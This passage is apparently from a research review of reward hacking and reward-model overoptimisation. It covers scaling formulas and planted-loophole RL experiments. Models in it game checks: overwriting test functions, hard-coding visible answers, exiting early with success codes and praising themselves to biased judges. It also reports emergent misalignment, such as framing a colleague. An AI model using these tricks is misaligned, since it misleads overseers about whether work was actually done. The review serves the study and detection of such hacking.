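For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \quad \text{with a gold score of } b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

Some invented coefficients illustrate this. If best-of-n has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. If reinforcement learning has $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55. The two KL values are not comparable as amounts of optimisation, since reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score.

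The share of the peak score that remains depends only on how far past the peak the policy has gone, whatever the coefficients:

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

The gold-model curves have a turning point but no sharp transition, so a developer who overshoots the peak by a tenth loses almost nothing. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, halving a penalty turned a policy that was better than human drivers into one more than twenty times worse. The eventual loss on the gold-model curves can be just as serious, however.

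In these experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty acted like stopping early, so the developer still has to know where to stop. The theoretical stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues addresses this problem in small tasks.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Both coefficients change smoothly with the proxy reward model's parameter count, roughly logarithmically. Under reinforcement learning, $a$ is almost the same at every size, while $b$ falls as the model grows. Because $b$ appears in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects. In the invented example, cutting $b$ from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106 and raises the peak score from 1.48 to 1.86.

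More training data also raised the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a formula by treating optimisation as a search for the best of many answers, guided only by $M$ comparisons. If gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain more than

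$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. A policy that stays close to its starting point cannot favour good answers strongly enough, and a policy with few comparisons cannot tell which answers are good. The sensible limit on KL divergence is where these two constraints meet, so it should grow with the logarithm of $M$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

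They tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent and $\sqrt{M}$ only 80.3 per cent. The peak grows very slowly with data, but these results barely separate the two best formulas. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The tests only selected and reweighted sampled answers, so they do not show whether either formula holds for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

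Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. In the simulators of Pan and colleagues, it was often the larger networks that found the hack. Gao and colleagues' comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for a general rule. The results may also differ because both of their policies could already write many kinds of answer, whereas the small traffic networks may never have found the policy of blocking the slip road.

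Collecting new comparisons during training moves the peak in gold score to a larger KL distance. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same across rounds, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small open models. In the first round the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy worked best, because policies that had overoptimised were hard to recover.

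### Why these curves have no jump

A learned reward model makes many small errors, and a policy exploits more of them as it moves away from its starting point. A loophole in a coding task, however, is usually a single trick. The tests either accept a hard-coded answer or reject it, so a policy that finds the trick can earn the full reward immediately.

Experiments with several reward models support this explanation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They optimised against either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling the decline disappeared up to $n = 12{,}500$, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO it shrank, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. This method works only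 if the five models overrate different answers, so it would not help with a coding loophole, where every copy of the test suite accepts the same trick. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar gain from lowering the scores of answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

More direct evidence comes from rewards in which a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three stronger models as the reference. When a weak checker graded answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Training produced more errors of each kind, but the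 mix barely changed. The checker kept crediting criteria that the answer only partly met, points that the answer only implied, and claims that were only on the right topic.

Best-of-n sampling also smooths the curve, because one extra answer changes the selection with probability only $1/(n+1)$. Suppose the proxy gives its top score to a worthless trick that the policy writes once in a million answers. Best-of-n would select it 0.1 per cent of the time at $n = 1{,}000$, 10 per cent at about 105,000 and 90 per cent at about 2.3 million. The gold score could keep rising until the trick was selected often, then collapse over about three nats. In an experiment that stopped at $n = 60{,}000$, the trick would be selected only 6 per cent of the time and the collapse could easily be missed, so a smooth curve up to that point does not rule out a rare, discrete exploit.

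Averaging over many tasks can also hide sharper changes. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n to a robot policy. A simulator with deliberate errors chose the actions, and the correct simulator supplied the true reward. Over all 60 task settings, the share of attempts that finished the task safely rose from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent as $n$ went from 1 to 75. But in one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, it fell from 34 to 14 per cent between $n = 30$ and $n = 50$, then partly recovered. Some of the sharpness of this drop may be due to chance, because the researchers highlighted this group for showing the effect and each of its figures is based on 50 attempts.

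### The same hump without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a reward model, by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants on summarising Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

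With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for an exact formula. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately and the largest was less prone to it, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in the simulators.

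Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons between the first two, with each preferred once. The DPO loss is then as low as possible whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. A policy that splits its choices evenly between them does this, but so can one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

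### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, so a developer might be able to choose a safe one by testing its accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that accuracy can be misleading when comparing different kinds of reward model. Its proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, supplied the labels.

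At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately. But the latter usually trained better policies, with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. These ratings use the Elo scale, which derives them from pairwise contests. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With the matching judge that answered immediately, it peaked at 961. The cause is unclear because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

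The gold model may also misjudge the stories that optimised policies write. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and optimised policies write differently. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) observes that a constant bias shifts the whole curve, so it cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy rises. A bias that grows as the policy changes could produce an apparent decline in the gold score or hide a real one.

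### Robots that succeed more and cheat more

A policy's success rate, even when measured exactly, can rise while a hack becomes more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms using visual reward models, which score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. The simulator recorded which objects had moved, so the researchers needed no gold model. One task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and opening the upper drawer instead counted as a "wrong-object failure". Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

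| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a visual reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Testing the reward model's accuracy first would not have helped either. Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 85 per cent, because most failures were feeble attempts, easy to spot. Its AUROC was 54 per cent, close to chance, when separating successes from wrong-drawer attempts.

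Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same exponential formula as in the three-option example, where optimisation favours each outcome according to its proxy score. Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with. On the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts both scored above the overall average, so both replaced feeble attempts. Under stronger optimisation, wrong-object attempts can displace successes if they have the highest scores, and the true reward then falls. This happened in two runs with a restricted version of the policy.

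Developers can use this explanation to test for the problem before training. They collect attempts from the untrained policy, label them and check whether the reward model scores the wrong-object failures above the attempts they compete with. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In a cube-stacking task, the researchers correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 69 per cent of attempts after training, up from 20 per cent, while in the other two the error disappeared.

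The researchers repaired the reward by re-rendering each attempt with all objects not named in the instruction returned to their original places, and giving those images to Robometer. With this repair, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The problem and the repair both carried over to a real robot arm. In 120 trials for each reward, the arm opened the wrong drawer 24.2 per cent of the time after training on Robometer and 10.8 per cent after training on the repaired reward, and the success rates were almost the same.

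The evidence covers two simulated tasks, one of which was also run on hardware. The test requires that someone name the bad outcome in advance and that the untrained policy already produce it sometimes. The test could not flag a trick that appears only after much training, because the trick would be missing from the first attempts.

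## Language models trained with a planted loophole

Many small errors in a reward model produce a gradual decline, but a loophole that earns full reward on its first use can spread much faster. To study this, researchers plant a loophole in a task, train a small language model on it with GRPO, and record how many answers use the loophole at each step. In most of these runs, hacking eventually goes from rare to dominant, often within a few dozen steps. The timing depends mainly on how often the model already produces the hack and how much reward it can get without hacking.

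### The takeoff curve

The simplest case is Prime Intellect's secret-word experiment, which trains a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for 100 steps of 128 answers each. In one set of runs, the prompt is to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run secretly rewards a different word.

Let $p$ be the share of answers that contain the word, and suppose that each step multiplies the odds of the word, $p/(1-p)$, by the same factor $e^k$. The share then grows as

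$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p\,(1-p)$$

While the word is rare, its share grows by a nearly constant percentage per step. Growth slows near the end because few answers still lack the word. The logarithm of the odds rises by $k$ per step and equals zero when $p$ is one half, so the time to reach one half from a starting share $p_0$ is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

Before training, 7.8 per cent of the stories contained "forgotten", and a run that rewarded the word raised this share to one half in 11 steps. That gives $k = 2.47/11 = 0.22$. "Midnight" started at 1.6 per cent and took 18 steps, which gives $k = 4.14/18 = 0.23$. The starting rates differ by a factor of five, so the agreement between the two values of $k$ is some evidence for the formula. The formula implies that doubling the starting rate saves about three steps, and Prime Intellect reports a saving of three to five.

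By the same formula, with $k$ at 0.23, the share climbs from 1 to 50 per cent in 20 steps and from 1 to 99 per cent in 40. In separate runs that used more detailed prompts and rewarded the word "silver", Prime Intellect saw the share go from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. A developer who inspected a checkpoint every 50 steps could find no sign of the hack in one checkpoint and see it in nearly every answer in the next.

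Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward within a group of answers peaks within two steps of the point where half of the answers contain the word. This is expected, because a reward that is either 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a 1, and this is highest at $p = 1/2$. The peak therefore coincides with the takeover and gives no early warning.

### Why rare hacks start late

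The formula fails for the rarest words. The table compares the observed times with two predictions, both using $k = 0.227$, the average of the values from the two common words.

| Word | Starting rate | Steps to one half, by the formula | Allowing for steps without the word | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 24 | 27 | 44 |
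| Copper | 0.31% | 25 | 33 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 28 | 46 | Over 100 |

The formula assumes that the word is present at every step, but each step contains only 128 answers. At a rate of 0.16 per cent, the word appears in fewer than one step in five, and training cannot reinforce it in the others. The fourth column assumes that a step without the word leaves its odds unchanged and that every other step multiplies them by the usual factor. This explains some of the delay, but a large unexplained delay remains for "Tuesday".

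Uncertainty in the starting rates could explain much of the rest. The published rates all equal whole-number counts out of 640 answers, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A word seen once in 640 answers could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.87 per cent. If the true rate of "Tuesday" was 0.05 per cent, the predicted time rises to about 100 steps, and a word that rare would still appear at least once in 640 answers about a quarter of the time. Each word also seems to have had only one run, so chance in the early steps could have shifted any of these times.

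Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate is low enough to be safe, since even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent by step 100 and was still climbing. The evidence supports this for behaviours that a model produces once in several hundred or a few thousand answers. A behaviour with a rate of one in a million would appear in about one step in 7,800 at this batch size, so most training runs would end before they could reward it.

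A hack must also be rewarded when it appears, as the secret word always is. For less reliable hacks, Lyu and colleagues tested whether their product of starting rate and acceptance rate predicts which one wins. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern by rule and recorded beforehand which of the others should win. The product predicted the winner in three of the four runs, and the acceptance rate alone predicted it in none.

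### Cheating examples in earlier training

If the starting rate matters this much, a model's earlier training can determine whether it hacks at all. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it. They first put eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters straight into reinforcement learning. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles even though the loophole was open.

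Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it occasionally rewrote the test instead. Those solutions also passed, so they stayed in the data and made up about 1.2 per cent of it, or some 190 examples.

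After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero, but most began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked in the first experiment, reached peak hacking rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96 per cent in the final test. The roughly 190 cheating examples caused the hacking in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers removed them from its fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model ended up solving about 78 per cent of the puzzles.

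By contrast, Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, and the rates of Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. To check whether the smaller models had seen too few hacks, the researchers fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. All three models were slowest to start hacking with the 5 per cent mixture. Llama3.2-3B reached about 80 per cent with every mixture, as the takeoff formula would predict, because a higher starting rate only shortens the wait before hacking takes off. The two Qwen models fit the formula less well. With the 5 per cent mixture they levelled off at about 19 and 40 per cent, compared with 45 to 52 per cent with the other mixtures, so something other than the starting rate was limiting them.

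The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama3.2-3B hacked far more after training on 100 cheating examples in a set of 2,000 than after training on 190 in a set of nearly 16,000.

Fine-tuning also influenced which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the checking function so that it always returned "true", as o4-mini had also done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning, left the tests alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Cheating also spread beyond the puzzles. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that a language-model judge classed as cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. There the model mostly hard-coded the visible test answers, so it had not simply memorised the trick from the puzzles.

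A hack that is common from the start takes over very quickly. In the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues, hacks rose from 56 to 98 per cent of accepted answers after 320 sampled answers, and their share rose in all five repeats.

### Competition from honest answers

GRPO reinforces a hack more strongly when fewer of the honest answers in its group succeed. Suppose one of a group's 16 answers is a hack that earns a reward of 1. If all the honest answers fail, the group's average reward is 1/16, and the hack scores 3.9 standard deviations above it. If seven honest answers succeed, the average is 1/2, and the hack scores only 1 standard deviation above it. If all 15 succeed, the hack's reward equals the average, so GRPO does not reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues make the same point about hard problems, where a hack is often the only rewarded answer in its group.

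In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A model earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if the code passes every test. It can also rewrite the test function, `run_tests()`, although the prompt never suggests doing so. Training lasted 200 steps of 256 answers each, and both models went through the same three phases in all five repeats.

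For about the first ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of their answers. Most of these attempts failed because the models replaced the tests with checks that their own solutions could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, but seldom succeeded. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that can never fail, and successful hacks soon dominated.

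Wu and Tang argue that scarce honest reward caused the return to hacking. They tested this by capping the number of correct answers that could count towards each update, at values from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and led to an earlier return to hacking. They also replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did.

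They suggest, less persuasively, that the second attempt at hacking worked because the honest phase had taught the models what a passing output looks like. A simpler explanation is that the runs contained two hacks with different starting rates. Rewriting the tests with real checks was common but seldom rewarded, so training suppressed it. Rewriting them to print instead of check was almost always rewarded but may have started out rare, in which case it would have needed those 25 steps to grow. This explanation, unlike theirs, predicts that the share of print-statement rewrites was already rising steadily during the honest phase.

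The retreat could also mislead a developer, because someone who tracked attempts to rewrite the tests would have seen them fade after step 10 and might have concluded that training had solved the problem. By the end of training, however, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9 per cent of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9 per cent. When the researchers took away write access, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 15.2 per cent for a copy trained without the loophole. It had learned to hack instead of learning to solve the problems, and the hacking had hidden this. A signal in both models' activations also rose with the hack rate.

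In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a similar loophole with more repeats. They mention in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, that function replaces the real one. They count an answer as a hack only if it passes the model's own tests and fails the real ones.

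In an earlier version of this experiment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers before training, and hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps. At that rate, only about one step in five would contain an attempt among its 256 answers, as with "Tuesday" in the secret-word runs. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, settled on a working hack in about 25 steps.

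Wong and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the problems, with ten runs of 400 steps at each level. They counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers. On their standard problems, of which the untrained model solved 20 per cent, all ten runs hacked. On an easier set, of which it solved 49 per cent, six did, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. If difficulty made no difference, the four runs that did not hack would all fall in the easier group about 4 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

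To test whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking, the researchers extended the ten runs on easier problems to 800 steps. Neither the hack rates nor the success rates changed significantly. This suggests that the honest runs had settled. However, the learning rate declines over a run, and if it was already close to zero at step 400, the extra steps were a weak test. The same settings therefore produced some runs that hacked and some that did not, as in the traffic simulator near its threshold. The hack offers little advantage to a model that becomes good at the problems early enough.

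### Tasks that are too easy

Prime Intellect's results appear to contradict this, because very easy tasks also led to early hacking in its experiments. The prompts list up to nine requirements for a short text, such as writing exactly five sentences or using no commas. The visible reward measures how well the text meets these requirements, the hidden reward is for the word "silver", and the model trains on a weighted average of the two. The table shows how long it took for "silver" to appear in half of the answers under different visible rewards.

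| Visible reward | Behaviour of the visible reward | Steps for "silver" to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if the text meets every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Paid if the text meets any one requirement | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

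When every answer in a group earns the same visible reward, whether zero or perfect, only the word distinguishes the answers. When the visible reward varies and the model can still improve it, the two rewards compete for each update. Prime Intellect concludes that tasks of moderate difficulty are the most resistant to hacking.

The evidence for this is thin. Prime Intellect gives one figure for each setting, so the difference between 51 and 58 steps could be chance. The word's rate also reached one half in every setting, so moderate difficulty delayed the takeoff by at most about 40 steps. Prime Intellect's tests of warnings in the prompt show how erratic single runs can be. A prompt that forbade writing about metals brought the takeoff forward from step 64 to step 41 in the 1-billion-parameter model, perhaps because it made words like "silver" more prominent. A prompt that permitted the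 model to optimise for any scoring pattern also brought the takeoff forward in that model, to step 51, but a 3-billion-parameter model with the same prompt did not hack within 100 steps.

The findings on easy tasks conflict because the two loopholes affect reward differently. In the coding experiments, a hack earns exactly the same reward as an honest solution, so it is useless on a problem the model can already solve. The secret word earns a bonus on top of the visible reward, so including it improves the score of even a perfect answer. Easier problems should therefore protect against hacks that replace honest work, but not against hacks that add to it. Biases in a language-model judge often allow the second kind of hack, because a judge biased toward flattery will give extra credit to good and bad answers alike.

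### Discovery and spread under a biased judge

CHERRL, the environment Wang and colleagues built for their biased-judge experiments, has this additive structure. One judge scores an answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature, such as praising itself. The first judge's score serves as the true reward. Two researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

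Wang and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which two measures both cross a threshold. One is the average gap between the training reward and the first judge's score, and the other is the share of top-scoring answers that use the trick. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. The table gives the onset for the six runs that hacked, with the range over all 12 combinations.

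| Task | Judge's bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

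The paper attributes the differences in timing to the ratio in the last column, which compares how often good and bad answers contain the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 20/80 and 30/70, and the ratio is 0.58. A low ratio means the feature is more common in bad answers, so training towards good answers works against it. Within each task, a lower ratio went with a later onset.

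The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs, the particular-words bias on health questions and the format bias on instructions, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They conclude that the pattern held at every bonus size. But at both new sizes, the format bias had the higher ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) and hacking still began more than 180 steps later. Because the two runs used different tasks, this comparison neither refutes nor supports the explanation. The ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is. Blessing phrases in the instruction task and rigid formats on health questions never led to hacking, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of those features in those tasks.

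Once a hack has started, its speed $k$ in the takeoff formula can be calculated from any two points on the curve. With the standard bonus, the favoured words on health questions went from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps, which makes $k$ about 0.10. The rigid format took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent, which makes $k$ about 0.004, some 25 times lower. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear but then spread fast, which a developer watching those steps would have had little reason to expect.

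The late hack, self-praise, was also the most harmful. On a separate health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bias scored 47.4, but the model that learned self-praise scored only 36.1. Models trained with the other two biases that led to hacking on health questions scored slightly higher than the untrained model.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent, a language model with analysis tools, that looks for the onset using only the data a developer would have in ordinary training: the prompts, answers, training scores and scoring criteria at each step. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a trick, counts how often it appears across the run and then examines the steps where the count rises.

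The better of the agent's two versions missed the onset by 20 steps on average over the six hacking runs. Most of that error came from the format bias run, where the agent put the onset at step 383 instead of 301, which is still within the range that different thresholds give. Each run cost about five cents to analyse. Claude Code, a general programming agent, received the same logs and missed by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on its underlying model. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, even with access to the scores.

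The agent was better at finding when a hack began than at identifying what the hack was. For example, it described the blessing-phrase bias as padding with commentary. Its accuracy also depends heavily on its search method. An exploratory version with a different underlying model compared only the first and last steps of one run and placed the onset at step 631, when the hack was already everywhere, instead of step 116.

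Side effects of a hack might give such an agent more evidence. When Prime Intellect rewarded a model for using the word "Tuesday", the model wrote a different kind of forest story to fit the word in, and the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest story.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on runs in which hacking occurred, each with a single planted bias, so its rate of false alarms on honest runs is unknown. The agent also works from the log of a finished run, which includes the steps after hacking has taken over, when it is easiest to see. Detecting the onset during training would be harder. At $k = 0.23$, a developer would have about 20 steps between the first few hacks and the point where hacks are the majority.

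## Evidence from real training runs and released models

In the planted-loophole experiments, researchers chose the flaw, the model and how often to check for hacking. Evidence from ordinary development is less complete because a developer usually has one run, a few checkpoints and no reason to vary capability. This evidence can show that the proxy and the true reward diverged, but seldom how abruptly.

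### A search agent with too many ways to score

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, that answers questions by running searches. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms: one for how closely the answer matched the correct one, one for using words that appeared in the retrieved passages, and penalties for running too many searches, repeating a query and issuing malformed commands. Each term counted whether or not the answer was right, an unintended flaw that meant the agent could score well by making one well-formed search and copying a wrong answer from the results.

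| Step | Training score | Held-out accuracy | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Answers increasingly match the retrieved text |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | 88% match to retrieved text, about one search |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Overlong, truncated output |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Longer output limit did not help |

Verma writes that reward and accuracy split at step 1,302 and never rejoined, but the figures suggest two separate events. By step 1,000, accuracy had already fallen by a quarter while the training score held up, which fits reward hacking. At step 1,302 the training score collapsed too, and a policy that loses proxy reward is not exploiting the proxy. There are only two accuracy figures from before the collapse, so the first decline could have been gradual or sudden.

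The size of the decline is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the book, Verma warns about a 36-question evaluation whose ranking of models changed when the test grew to 500 questions. A 6.9-point decline would amount to two or three answers on the smaller test and about 35 on the larger one.

Verma's repair was to make the four extra terms depend on correctness. If $c$ is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and $B$ is the weighted sum of the other terms, the new reward is

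$$R = c + c\,\sigma(c)\,B$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier on $B$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully correct one, so good habits no longer earn anything by themselves. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The method needs a model that already gets some answers right, since otherwise the multiplier is nearly always zero.

In later comparisons, a run with the original, ungated sum got worse but did not collapse, and a run that rewarded only correctness did collapse, with the agent flooding the search tool with requests. The flawed sum may therefore explain the falling accuracy, while the collapse had at least one other cause.

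### Production environments with planted knowledge

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, came closer to a frontier developer's training by using coding environments from Anthropic's production training. However, the researchers told the model about three ways to cheat in them, either in the prompt or by adding synthetic documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, to earlier training. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests finish, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests report their results.

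MacDiarmid and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the point where more than 2 per cent of episodes contained a hack. At about the same point, the model began to misbehave on tests unrelated to coding. This spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task is called emergent misalignment. The experiment can show what else changes once hacking is established, but not when a model would have found the hacks unaided, because the documents and prompts made them easier to find.

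Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used open models because outsiders don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments. The models were Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems with the same three loopholes.

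When the prompt described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty. When the models knew about the tricks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. After training on the documents, the models mentioned the tricks in 25 to 30 per cent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the original models. But they almost never used the tricks unprompted before reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models as assistants, while the Olmo models started from an earlier stage, which may explain part of the difference in hacking.

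The broader misbehaviour was much less consistent than the hacking. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned answers over six tests, and the four Olmo runs that learned from documents scored between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent. In the highest-scoring run, the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65 per cent of attempts at one test, which contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. A copy of the same model trained with the loopholes closed also drifted towards misbehaviour, so the score is weaker evidence that hacking caused the misbehaviour.

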